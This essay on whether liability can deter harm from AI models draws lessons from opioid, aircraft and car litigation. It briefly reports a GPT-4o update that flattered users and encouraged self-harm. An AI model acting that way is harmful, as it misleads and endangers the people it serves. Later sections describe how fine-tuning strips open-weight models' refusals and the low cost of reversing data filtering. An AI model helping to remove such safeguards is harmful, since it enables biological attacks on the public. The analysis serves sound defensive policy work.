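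Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, is a hard case for the view that penalties deter misconduct. In 2007 an affiliate pleaded guilty to misleading the public about the drug's risk of addiction, and the company paid about $600 million. Yet according to the Department of Justice's *Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma Sentenced for Fraud and Kickback Conspiracies*, Purdue spent the next ten years marketing opioids to hundreds of prescribers whom it had good reason to suspect. It also misled the DEA about its efforts to prevent diversion, and used those prescribers' sales to justify requests to make more of the drug. The penalty was evidently too small to change the conduct of a company earning billions.

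Purdue filed for bankruptcy in September 2019, facing thousands of lawsuits. Its owners, the Sackler family, had received about $10.7 billion from the company between 2008 and 2018, though they said nearly half went on taxes. In 2024, the Supreme Court struck down an earlier settlement because it would have shielded the family from claims by people who had not agreed to it. The final plan took effect on 1 May 2026. Davis Polk's *Purdue Pharma completes chapter 11 restructuring*, by the company's own lawyers, values it at about $7.4 billion in cash, up to $7 billion of it from the Sacklers. A new company, Knoa Pharma, has taken over the business under an independent monitor. It may not market opioids, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Announces $7.4 Billion Purdue Pharma and Sackler Family Opioid* (2026).

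The dispute over the family's money continues. In late October a bankruptcy judge refused to halt the sale of Richard Sackler's Connecticut mansion, which is to help fund the settlement (Colliander, 2026, *Sacklers lyxvilla ska säljas*).

What Purdue paid depended largely on how much money it had. Mulvihill reports that the federal government agreed to collect $225 million of the $8.3 billion in penalties it had negotiated, to leave more for other claimants. Victims can expect between $8,000 and $16,000 each. Regulators had also failed. At Purdue's sentencing in April, the judge criticised the government for approving OxyContin and for missing signs of abuse.

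### What made the lawsuits possible

These lawsuits depended on evidence that the drug system routinely produces, much of it because regulators require it. Approval files record what a company tested and what it told officials. Without such a requirement, the threat of lawsuits can discourage testing, because a company that finds a danger has created evidence against itself. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan expects liability to have this effect on leading AI developers. He concludes that liability alone would be inadequate and in some respects perverse, and that government or independent experts should check how developers investigate risks.

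Prescriptions link a particular patient to a particular drug. To claim from the Vioxx settlement, people needed records showing that they had received at least 30 pills and had suffered a heart attack or stroke soon after taking the drug. Mulvihill describes a mother who expects nothing from the Purdue settlement for her son's death because she cannot find proof from 23 years ago that a doctor prescribed him OxyContin. Someone who downloads an open-weight model needs no prescription and may leave no record that victims could find.

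Batch records and adverse-event reports let officials trace a problem to its source while there is still time to act. In 1999, about 15 reports of a bowel obstruction in infants were enough for American health officials to suspend a new rotavirus vaccine, less than a year after it came into use. This works because doctors see many separate injuries and know which product each patient received. A single catastrophic bioweapon attack would not provide such a series of early warnings.

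Defendants also need enough money to pay. Merck's settlement came to about a fifth of one year's sales, so the company could pay and stay in business. Purdue could not cover the claims against it, even with its owners' contribution. The harm from a biological attack could exceed the resources of much larger companies.

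## What made aircraft and cars safer?

Flying and driving have become far safer since the middle of the twentieth century. As with medicines, regulators, courts and customers all put pressure on companies at the same time, so it is hard to tell whose pressure worked. But legislators sometimes changed liability for only some aircraft or in only some states, so researchers could compare those with the rest. The comparisons are fairly good evidence that liability affects how carefully people fly and drive, but they provide little evidence about people who crash on purpose.

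### Certification and crash investigation

American airlines cannot carry passengers in a new model of aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified its design. The manufacturer must use calculations, ground tests and test flights to show that the design meets published safety standards. If a danger appears later, the FAA can order every owner of that model to inspect or repair their aircraft, and can ground the whole fleet.

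The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, is independent of the FAA and cannot make rules or fine anyone, so it has little reason to protect airlines or the regulator. It publishes the probable cause of each crash and recommends changes. Federal law keeps its conclusions about the cause out of lawsuits for damages, although lawyers can use the facts its investigators gather. Pilots can also report their own mistakes to NASA in confidence, and the FAA usually waives the penalty if the breach was unintentional. In aviation, these arrangements ease the kind of fear of lawsuits that Ramakrishnan expects will discourage AI developers from testing.

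Small commuter airlines offer some evidence that regulation itself saved lives. In 1978 the FAA tightened its rules on their pilots, training, maintenance and equipment. Their passenger death rate in 1979–85 was less than half the rate in 1970–78, and most of the improvement came in accidents caused by equipment failure, pilot error and weather, which the new rules addressed. But the commuter airlines that partnered with Allegheny, a larger airline, had matched the jet airlines' safety record during the 1970s. Allegheny may have imposed high standards on its partners before the regulator did, in order to protect its own reputation.

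### What happened when aircraft makers stopped being liable

Makers of small private planes faced a wave of lawsuits from the 1970s. Victims could sue over any plane a company had ever built, and thousands of planes from the 1930s and 1940s were still flying. Annual sales of civil aircraft other than airliners fell from about 18,000 in 1978 to 928 in 1994, and the industry blamed liability. That year Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which ended manufacturers' liability for most accidents involving planes more than 18 years old with fewer than 20 seats.

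Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, found that accidents involving old planes decreased after the law ended owners' right to sue the manufacturers. If the threat of lawsuits had been keeping those planes safe, accidents should have increased. The law made an unusually good experiment because a manufacturer can do very little about a plane it sold 18 years ago, so the right to sue changed while the plane stayed the same.

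Helland and Tabarrok used records of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003. They compared older planes with younger ones before and after the law, and followed planes that turned 18 in the years after it passed. Both methods showed a fall of about 11% in a plane's yearly chance of an accident. At 1993 accident levels, that would mean about 150 fewer accidents and 58 fewer deaths a year. When they repeated the analysis as if Congress had passed the law in 1987, they found no effect, as expected. A narrower comparison of planes aged 17 and 19 showed a fall of about 15%, but the estimate was too imprecise to be strong evidence. Tabarrok reported in a Marginal Revolution post, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), that the final version of the study put the fall at 13.6%.

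Helland and Tabarrok's explanation is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear the cost. Once pilots and owners could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer, they had more reason to avoid accidents. Night flying, which is more dangerous, fell by about two-thirds in the affected models, though few of them had flown much at night before. Owners retired old planes sooner, and pilots were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. The data on seat belts and flight plans came only from planes that had crashed, so Helland and Tabarrok also looked at crashes that officials blamed on weather alone, where the pilots should have been more typical. The change in behavior is still a little surprising, since pilots were already risking their lives whether or not their families could sue.

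Like the maker of a 20-year-old plane, a developer that has published a model's weights no longer controls how the product is used. Helland and Tabarrok's result doesn't establish that ending the developer's liability would be harmless, because they deliberately held manufacturers' care constant and so couldn't test whether liability had led manufacturers to design safer planes. The people who became more careful were also protecting themselves. Congress kept liability in cases where users' self-interest can't be relied on to protect victims. As AVweb's *GARA* explains, people on the ground can still sue over an old plane, and so can victims if the manufacturer knowingly misled the FAA. Most victims of a biological attack would be in the same position as people on the ground.

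### What a crash costs an airline

Airlines also have a reputation to lose. Mitchell and Maloney (1989), in *Crisis in the Cockpit?*, used share prices after 56 fatal accidents between 1964 and 1987 to estimate this loss. They compared each airline's shares with the market to isolate investors' reaction to the crash. After the 34 accidents that involved pilot error, the airline's shares fell by about 1.6% on the first day and 2.3% over two days. After the other 22, where the airline was not at fault, the estimated fall was about half as large and very uncertain.

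Mitchell and Maloney concluded that airlines lose market value only after crashes that are their fault. That would be the right incentive, but the difference between at-fault crashes and others was not statistically significant. Insurance already covered most of the direct costs. Mitchell and Maloney estimated that higher premiums after a crash accounted for a third to a half of the fall in market value, so damage to reputation could explain at most the rest. The fall averaged $22 million to $31 million in 1990 dollars.

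That is a small penalty for a fatal crash, but reputation could still be a strong restraint. Investors know that even careful airlines sometimes crash, so they may learn little from one accident, and an airline that persistently neglected safety might lose far more. Brookings' *Airlines Are Safer Than Ever* argues that market pressure put Air Florida out of business after its 1982 crash in Washington and forced ValuJet to change its name after its 1996 crash in Florida. But Air Florida was already in financial trouble, and the FAA grounded ValuJet for three months, so neither case shows the effect of reputation alone.

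The same difficulty arises with manufacturers. In 1979, after a McDonnell Douglas DC-10 crashed in Chicago and killed 273 people, the company's shares fell by about 10% in four days, then by another 10% when the FAA grounded every DC-10. A study of 18 routes found no sign that passengers avoided the DC-10 for long once it was flying again, so investors may have worried mainly about what the regulator would make the company do.

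### How certification failed on the Boeing 737 MAX

Two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people despite all these protections. The plane's flight-control software could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the pilots could not regain control.

The FAA had certified the aircraft. The agency has never had enough staff to check every part of a modern airliner, so it lets the manufacturer's employees do much of the certification work. Boeing made the software more powerful during development. It later admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA officials who decided what training airline pilots would need. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The agency let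 the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a solution.

Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the United States. Most of the money went to its airline customers, $500 million went to the victims' families, and $243.6 million was a criminal fine. Prosecutors later accused Boeing of breaking the agreement, but in November 2025 a judge dismissed the charge at their request after Boeing accepted a new deal worth about $1.1 billion. The grounding and its consequences cost the company more than $20 billion. Boeing had strong financial reasons to avoid these crashes, including the prospect of lawsuits from hundreds of families, but these did not make it catch the fault in time.

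Regulators did better after the second crash, grounding the 737 MAX worldwide within days. American airlines could not fly it again for 20 months. In 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over the company employees who do certification work on its behalf. An AI regulator could repeat the original mistake if it relied mainly on developers for information about their own models.

### Car safety rules and recalls

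The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 created federal safety standards for cars, which now cover brakes, seat belts, airbags and much else. Manufacturers certify their own cars and do not need the government's approval before selling a new model, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) buys some cars to test. Manufacturers must also tell owners about safety defects, and since 1974 the government has been able to make them repair the cars for free.

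In 1966 about 5.5 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, and the rate is now below 1.5. But it had been falling for decades before the 1966 safety law, and better roads, emergency medicine and campaigns against drunk driving also helped. NHTSA's own researchers credited car safety technologies with saving about 613,000 lives between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts. Manufacturers introduced some of those technologies before any rule required them, so the figure overstates what regulation achieved by itself.

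Setting standards has also become harder. Coglianese, a legal scholar, told a Senate committee that many experts believe officials spend too much time building a record for each new rule because the officials fear a court will strike it down. The main evidence for this view is a study of NHTSA's first two decades by the legal scholars Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst. Mashaw and Harfst (2017) later described how the agency turned to non-binding guidance and voluntary agreements with the industry. The industry accepted this approach without going to court, but Mashaw and Harfst leave open whether it made cars much safer.

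Recalls work only if owners bring their cars in, and many do not. In 2021 Congress told NHTSA to study how recall notices could persuade more owners to do so, according to the agency's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates*. McDonald (2009), in *Do Auto Recalls Benefit the Public?*, complained that nobody had established whether the safety benefits of recalls justified their cost. He was a lawyer for Volkswagen, which had an interest in the answer, but NHTSA's own advisory council had made the same criticism.

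### What lawsuits added to car safety

The 1966 law left people free to sue carmakers. *Product Liability and Innovation* (National Academies, 1994) explains that since the early 1970s, victims have been able to claim for the extra injuries a defect causes in a collision, even if the defect did not cause the collision. A manufacturer therefore cannot escape liability just because another driver was careless. Crashes are a predictable part of a car's use, so the manufacturer has to design for them.

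Lawsuits can also reveal defects that regulators have missed. Lawyers can demand a company's internal documents, question its engineers under oath and pay experts to dismantle the parts. *The Role of Private Litigation in the Automotive Recall Process* (Reynolds, 2017) examined recalls that came after private lawsuits. They were on average four times larger than other recalls, and most involved more dangerous defects, according to *Litigation's Safety Role* (2019), a summary by the Center for Justice & Democracy, which campaigns for the right to sue. The difference in size doesn't prove that the lawsuits caused the recalls, though, because lawyers prefer cases about serious defects in popular cars.

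One of Reynolds's examples makes the causal link more convincing. General Motors knew for about a decade that a faulty ignition switch could shut off a moving car's engine and disable its airbags. NHTSA twice considered opening an investigation and decided against it. Then the parents of Brooke Melton, who had died in one of the cars, sued the company. Their engineer discovered that General Motors had changed the switch without changing the part number. The company began recalling the cars in February 2014, eventually paid compensation for 124 deaths and forfeited $900 million to the government.

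But lawyers work for their clients, which can conflict with protecting the public. In 2001 The New York Times reported that a safety consultant and several lawyers had noticed a pattern of Firestone tyre failures in 1996 but did not tell NHTSA for four years, partly because an inconclusive investigation might have damaged their cases. Most of the deaths from the tyres occurred in those years. Settlements also often keep evidence secret. Reuters' *How secrecy in U.S. courts hobbles regulators* argues that this deprives regulators of warnings they may not get from their own complaint databases, which are unreliable.

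The most famous story about carmakers and lawsuits is about the Ford Pinto, and much of the popular version is wrong. In 1977 the magazine Mother Jones reported that between 500 and 900 people had burned to death because of the position of the car's fuel tank. It also accused Ford of calculating that paying damages would cost less than fixing the tank. In 1991 the law professor Gary Schwartz put the number of deaths at 27. He found that the Pinto was about as safe overall as other small cars of its time, although it had a worse record for fires after rear-end collisions.

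Ford sent the notorious "Pinto memo" to NHTSA to oppose a proposed rule. The memo compared the cost of changing 12.5 million vehicles from all manufacturers, $137 million, with the value to society of preventing deaths and injuries from rollover fires, $49.5 million. Ford used NHTSA's own figure for the value of a life. The memo did not estimate what Ford would pay in damages, so the Pinto case is poor evidence that companies treat lawsuits as just another business expense.

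The Pinto case is better evidence that lawsuits and regulation can reinforce each other. In 1974, NHTSA rejected a request to investigate the car. Lawyers for Richard Grimshaw, a badly burned passenger, later obtained the memo, and Mother Jones published its article. The agency opened an investigation two days later. In February 1978, a jury awarded Grimshaw and another family $127.8 million, which the judge greatly reduced. In May, the agency told Ford that the fuel system was defective, and a month later Ford recalled 1.5 million cars.

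### Whether liability makes drivers more careful

Like companies, drivers may be unable to pay for the harm they cause. Massachusetts made liability insurance compulsory in 1927, and 45 states had done so by 1997. The requirement gives victims some compensation and makes drivers with few assets pay at least a premium towards the risk they impose, but it also means that insured drivers have less to lose from a crash.

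Cohen and Dehejia (2003) analyzed state records from 1970 to 1998 in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*. Compulsory insurance reduced the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from about 12.9%. They estimated that road deaths rose by about 2% for each percentage point of drivers who became insured. The overall effect of the insurance laws on deaths was unclear, possibly because people who stayed uninsured were now breaking the law and drove more carefully to avoid being caught.

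Cohen and Dehejia also studied no-fault laws, which 16 states had adopted by 1975. Under these laws, a driver's own insurer pays for the driver's injuries no matter who caused the crash, and people can sue only over more serious harm. They found that the laws increased road deaths by about 6%, which would mean at least 2,400 more deaths a year if every state had such a law.

Some earlier studies found more deaths under no-fault, one found fewer, and others found no clear difference. Cohen and Dehejia argue that these studies didn't separate the effects of no-fault and compulsory insurance, which most states introduced together. Their estimate became smaller and lost statistical significance when they looked only at the years close to each change in the law. Cummins, Phillips and Weiss, in *The Incentive Effects of No Fault Automobile Insurance*, also found higher rates of fatal accidents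 in no-fault states between 1982 and 1994. On balance, the evidence suggests that no-fault increases deaths, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

In both this study and the aircraft study, the person at the controls responded to a change in what a crash would cost them. No-fault laws made crashes cheaper for drivers who injured others. Aircraft accidents fell after Congress reduced manufacturers' liability in 1994, which made crashes more expensive for pilots and owners. If a model's user is the one who controls the danger, liability would work best on the user, but that is little help when the user is a terrorist.

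### When the crash is deliberate

Almost nobody involved in an accident wanted it to happen. A pilot whose carelessness causes a fatal crash usually dies in it, so rules and lawsuits only have to strengthen a motive pilots already have. Damages don't deter an attacker who expects to die or go to prison. Liability can prevent attacks only by making companies guard their products against criminals, and its record of doing so is much less encouraging.

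Long before 2001, airlines could see that a terrorist attack might bring both liability and ruin. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over the Scottish town of Lockerbie, killing 259 people on board and 11 on the ground. An American jury found in 1992 that Pan Am had committed wilful misconduct by failing to follow the rules on unaccompanied bags. By then the airline had gone out of business. Yet other airlines still left passenger screening to contractors who paid so little that annual staff turnover at the largest American airports averaged more than 100% in the late 1990s.

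On September 11, 2001, hijackers flew three airliners into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon, and a fourth crashed in Pennsylvania. Nearly 3,000 people died, most of them on the ground. Eleven days later, a new law limited the airlines' liability for the attacks to their insurance coverage, reportedly about $1.5 billion per aircraft. Congress soon extended similar protection to others, including aircraft manufacturers. The law also created a fund to compensate families without proof of fault if they gave up the right to sue the airlines. About 97% of the families of those killed accepted, and the fund paid about $7 billion to them and to injured survivors.

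Some families went to court instead. The airlines argued that they owed no duty to people in the buildings, but in *In re September 11 Litigation* (2003), Judge Alvin Hellerstein held that airlines and their security contractors could owe such a duty because deaths on the ground were a foreseeable result of a hijacking. He also let claims go ahead against Boeing for making cockpit doors that hijackers could force open. So a manufacturer might be liable for what criminals did with an aircraft that otherwise worked properly.

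The ruling was preliminary, and the families would still have had to prove negligence. The last death case settled in 2011, and no jury decided whether the airlines had been negligent. The ruling made it easier to hold companies responsible for an attack, but the cap ensured that this one would not cost the airlines more than their insurers could pay. In terms of Shavell's model, Congress responded to the harm by lowering the most that the firms could lose. If other companies expect similar help after a catastrophe, they have less reason to prevent one.

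Government rules changed aviation security more directly. Congress gave passenger screening to a new federal agency, and the FAA required airlines to fit stronger cockpit doors by April 2003. Nobody has repeated the September 11 attacks since, though passengers are now also more likely to fight back, and terrorists may have chosen other targets. The stronger doors also made it possible for a Germanwings co-pilot to lock the captain out of the cockpit in March 2015 and crash the plane into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

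Attacks with cars and lorries have had even less effect on manufacturers. In July 2016, a man drove a rented lorry into crowds in Nice and killed 86 people. On January 1, 2025, another man killed 14 in New Orleans with a rented pickup truck. Victims rarely sue the manufacturer because they would struggle to point to a defect. The vehicle responded to its driver's controls as it should, and nobody sells one that drives normally but reliably prevents its driver from hitting a crowd.

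A rental company is an easier target for a lawsuit, since it deals with the attacker in person. Some states used to hold vehicle owners liable for harm done by anyone who drove with their permission. In 2005 a federal law, the Graves Amendment, ended this for rental and leasing companies, unless the company itself was negligent or committed a crime. A firm that rents to a visibly drunk customer can still be liable. But an attacker with a valid licence and a credit card looks like any other customer, so the law gives the firm little reason to investigate. Cities have had to protect crowds themselves, mostly with barriers. New Orleans was replacing its Bourbon Street barriers when the attack took place.

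Automatic brakes seem to have saved lives in an attack on a Christmas market in Berlin in December 2016. A terrorist drove a hijacked lorry into the market, killing 12 people, and German media reported that the brakes stopped it after 70 to 80 metres. European rules required such brakes on new heavy lorries to prevent accidental collisions. The attacker had taken the lorry only hours earlier and did not switch the brakes off.

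## What does a developer lose control of when weights are published?

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its influence over what happens to the model afterwards. Anyone who downloads the weights can keep them for years and take their time removing the safeguards. Makers of medicines, aircraft and cars also hand their products to strangers, but they and their regulators keep some influence after the sale. The developer of a closed model keeps more influence than a drug company does.

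| Function | Medicines, aircraft and cars | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before sale | Regulators approve medicines and aircraft designs; carmakers certify their own cars | Tests can cover the system that people will use | Tests can cover the model, but users can change it later |
| Control over who obtains it | Prescriptions and registered drug sellers; few checks on car buyers | Identity checks, refusals and bans | Almost none after full release |
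| Monitoring of use | Reports of side effects, crashes and suspicious orders | The developer can watch requests and accounts | Companies that run copies for others can watch their own customers |
| Correction of faults | New warnings, free repairs, compulsory inspections | One update reaches every user | Users decide whether to install an update |
| Recall | Officials can seize stock or ground a fleet | The developer can switch the model off | Websites can stop offering it, but existing copies remain |
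| Learning from small accidents | Investigators compare many separate injuries and crashes | Blocked attempts reveal new kinds of misuse | Most attempts stay hidden |

### Testing a product that its users can change

Approval before sale would be the easiest of these controls to apply to open-weight models. Until release, the developer has the only copies, so a regulator could examine the model much as the FDA examines a new medicine. But patients take the medicine the FDA assessed, whereas an attacker may use a version of the model that nobody tested.

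People who run a model themselves can train away its refusals and leave out any separate filters that came with it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them burdensome. Even a business that fine-tunes a model on harmless material can weaken its refusals by accident.

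A useful safety test therefore has to measure how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the model. OpenAI tried this for gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

### Choosing and watching users

A licence can forbid harmful uses of an open-weight model, but the developer has little means of enforcing it. *Beyond the Binary* gives the example of Meta's models, which Chinese users allegedly put to military use although the licence prohibited it. Someone planning mass murder has even less reason to comply.

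Cost is a more serious obstacle, because running and fine-tuning the largest models takes expensive hardware and expertise. Tse, Galeev and colleagues think this concentrates the risk among well-resourced attackers (*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026). But they also point out that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for anyone to download. People have already shared thousands of text models fine-tuned to disable safeguards, according to Casper and colleagues.

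A closed developer can see more of its customers' behaviour than the opioid distributors could, because it can read their requests to the model. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot see what people do with their own copies, and victims may lack the logs to show which model an attacker used.

Cloud companies that run open-weight models for customers can still watch for abuse, and developers can still look for patterns of misuse on their own hosted services, but an attacker can avoid both by running the model privately. Tse and colleagues openly acknowledge this loss, even though Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, co-wrote their framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI. Concordia AI also co-wrote an earlier framework for AI models in general. That framework relied on customer checks, filters and oversight of where people used the model, all of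 which depend on the developer running the service.

### Faults that stay in circulation

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with the larger version of gpt-oss, which had more than three million downloads a month from the hosting website Hugging Face. If testers had found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version but could not have made anyone install it.

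Car recalls also depend on owners' cooperation, but a driver has a selfish reason to get faulty brakes repaired, while an attacker wants the model to keep its fault. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) made this point when the best open-weight models were far weaker than they are now.

A developer also cannot easily withdraw a model after publishing its weights. The FDA could retrieve Elixir Sulfanilamide partly because customers could not make copies of it, as they can with model weights. Hosting websites can take a model down, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as a significant barrier to many casual wrongdoers. More determined people can find a copy elsewhere or use one they have already saved.

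Regulated industries also improve by studying frequent small failures, as with the rotavirus vaccine. Biological attacks are unlikely to provide these early warnings, but the developer of a closed model can partly compensate by studying the requests it blocks. They show what people are trying to do, so it can strengthen its safeguards before anyone succeeds. The developer of an open-weight model can't learn from failed attempts on other people's computers because it doesn't see them.

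Other misuse of open-weight models is common enough to study. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Developers can learn from this misuse when they design new models, but the old ones are still available.

### Why deterrence has to work before release

In the formula for a firm's costs, x was its spending on care and p(x) the chance of a disaster. A closed developer can keep adjusting x for as long as it offers the model. Once the weights are public, extra spending by the developer has almost no effect on p for the copies already in circulation. A lawsuit can make the developer more careful with its next model, and may make its competitors more careful too, but it can't repair the model that caused the harm. Liability can reduce the risk from that model only by influencing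 the developer before publication, when it decides what precautions to take, whether to publish the weights, and in what form.

The decision to publish weights matters much more because it cannot be reversed. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new model has a one in ten chance of being dangerous, and that the developer will find out after a month. A dangerous model would do an average of $10 million of harm per month over two years of use. If the developer keeps the model closed, it can withdraw the model after the first month, so the expected harm is $1 million. If it publishes the weights, it cannot withdraw them, and the expected harm is $24 million.

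A developer that expected to pay in full for any harm would have a far stronger reason to test an open-weight model thoroughly or keep its weights private. Liability can therefore work before release if the prospect of paying is frightening enough. But the developer has to judge the danger with what it knows at the time, which means predicting how easily people will be able to alter the model in a year or two. It also has to believe that a court would hold it responsible for publishing the weights, and it is uncertain whether a court would.

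After release, an open-weight developer could be more afraid than a closed one of creating evidence against itself, a fear Ramakrishnan describes. A closed developer that discovers a danger can remove it, which limits the damages it might owe. An open-weight developer can warn the public and change its plans for the next model, but finding a danger in the published one may help plaintiffs more than it helps the company.

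Developers can reduce the risk by releasing a model in stages, and regulators could require this for the most capable models. In August 2026, Z.AI let selected security partners test its GLM-5.3 model first, according to Tse and colleagues. It then offered wider access through its own service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Until it published the weights, Z.AI could still have changed its mind. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that every precaution before release matters more because release is irreversible.

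### Building protection into the weights

Some precautions still work after a developer publishes a model's weights. The most promising is to remove dangerous material from the training text. Refusal training makes a model decline dangerous requests but leaves the information in the weights, and an attacker can undo that training. If the developer removed the material before training, the attacker would have to train the model on it.

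In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on filtered text. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to dangerous biology, about one document in twelve. A less strict filter passed some of the flagged documents to a second AI model, which restored those it classified as harmless. The filtered models did no better than chance on one version of a test of biological knowledge, and they lost no measurable ability in other subjects.

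The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on relevant scientific text. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Attackers could usually defeat earlier safeguards, which developers had added after the main training, within a few hundred steps. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, so it is the sort of precaution that the threat of liability ought to encourage.

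The experiment has important limits. The models had 6.9 billion weights, while some open-weight models now have around a trillion. The test questions mostly measured recall, and they covered fairly harmless facts as a stand-in for dangerous ones. Filtered models could also answer questions well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a document containing the answer. An additional safeguard prevented this, but no combination of safeguards stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied documents. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find such documents may not need the model. That is only partly reassuring, since many participants in the 2025 laboratory trial chose plans that could not work even though they had internet access.

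Even 10,000 training steps cost little. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100 in computing if the attacker already had suitable data. Getting the data could be much harder. Developing the experiment's dataset and related tests cost more than $200,000, and the data was less dangerous than what a real attacker would want. So filtering probably offers useful protection against novices working alone. It offers less against a skilled group, and once such a group has published a retrained model, novices can use it.

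Maiwald and colleagues also tested filtering on specialised models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at predictions about viruses and barely affected their performance on other tasks. The filter had more effect on larger models and cost more to undo in them, but restoring the largest model's performance still took only about $80 of computing. The attacker's main obstacle was again getting the right data.

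Other results are more encouraging. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), filtering resisted hostile fine-tuning better than a leading method of making a finished model forget, and its advantage grew with model size. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with steps during the original training that actively made a model worse at medical text, their stand-in for dangerous knowledge. An attacker then needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning data to restore the knowledge than with filtering alone. The model had only a billion weights, so nobody yet knows whether the method would work as well on the most capable models.

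Casper and colleagues note that one attempt to filter gpt-oss's training data was ineffective, and that removing a whole field of science seems to work better than removing a narrow topic. A developer may therefore have to give up some of the model's knowledge of legitimate biology to get durable protection. It must make that choice before training, when it knows less about what the finished model will be able to do.

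### Closed models can fail too

A developer that keeps its weights private may not use the control this gives it. Attackers often get past closed models' safeguards, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Some closed developers also let customers fine-tune models through their services, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers used such a service to remove a model's protections. In both cases the developer can still investigate, close the account and fix the weakness.

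Theft is more dangerous, because it would put a closed model's weights in the hands of people who ignore the law and don't care about their reputations. The same safety report identified no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, but warned that AI data centres might not withstand the most capable attackers. A stolen model would be as hard to recall as a published one. But theft, unlike publication, is something the developer has strong commercial reasons to prevent, since leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

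### What publication makes possible

Open release also helps people trying to make AI safer. Researchers often need a model's weights to study how it works internally, and with the weights they can check a developer's claims without asking permission. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says open models have allowed widespread red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. O'Brien and colleagues published their own filtered models so others could study them.

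Published weights have benefits well beyond research. A hospital can run a model on its own computers without sending patients' records to an AI company, and a security team can keep confidential details of an attack on its network private in the same way. Small firms can build products without training a model themselves, which gives customers more choice. Speakers of minority languages can adapt a model that its developer never intended for them.

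In 2024, the NTIA concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but it recommended that the government prepare to act if models became more dangerous. Models have since become much more capable. This strengthens the case for restricting the most advanced ones, but not for restricting the many weaker models that provide the same kinds of benefit.

Seger and colleagues argue that developers could provide some of the benefits of open weights without publishing them, for example by giving outside researchers special access to closed models. That could support a good deal of safety research, but it would not help a hospital that cannot send its records elsewhere, or a business that wants to keep using a model after the developer withdraws it.

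## Would a court hold a developer liable for a stranger's attack?

The threat of a lawsuit can influence a developer before release only if the developer thinks the lawsuit might succeed. Suppose someone downloads an open-weight model, trains away its refusals, uses it to help make a biological weapon and attacks an American city. To win a negligence suit, survivors and bereaved families would have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure was both an actual and a proximate cause of their injuries.

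Judges would have to rely on older cases about criminals who misused other dangerous things, and those cases conflict. Much would depend on the motion to dismiss, an early stage at which the judge assumes the victims' allegations are true and decides whether the law would then give them a remedy. A dismissal would end the case before the victims could demand the company's internal documents. If the judge let the case proceed, the developer would face years of litigation, perhaps a jury, and strong pressure to settle.

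### Anthrax from a laboratory

In the autumn of 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to news organisations and politicians, killing five people. The widow of one victim, Robert Stevens, sued the federal government and Battelle, a private research organisation, alleging that the anthrax came from one of their laboratories and that poor security had let someone take it. The government replied that it owed no duty to a stranger and could not control an unknown criminal.

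In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), the Supreme Court of Florida ruled four to one for the widow on the question of duty. In Florida, anyone whose conduct creates a "foreseeable zone of risk" must take reasonable care, and the duty grows with the risk. The court held that a laboratory handling such dangerous material owes the general public reasonable care to keep others from taking and spreading it. One reason was that potential victims could do almost nothing to protect themselves once the material was out of the laboratory.

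American law rarely requires people to protect strangers from criminals, and the government argued that it had merely failed to prevent a crime. The court disagreed, because the laboratories had created the danger by choosing to work with anthrax. It drew on section 302B of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American law that judges often follow. Under that section, an act can be negligent if it creates an unreasonable risk that someone else will commit a crime. A lower Florida court had already applied the idea to a car rental company whose number plates helped robbers identify tourists.

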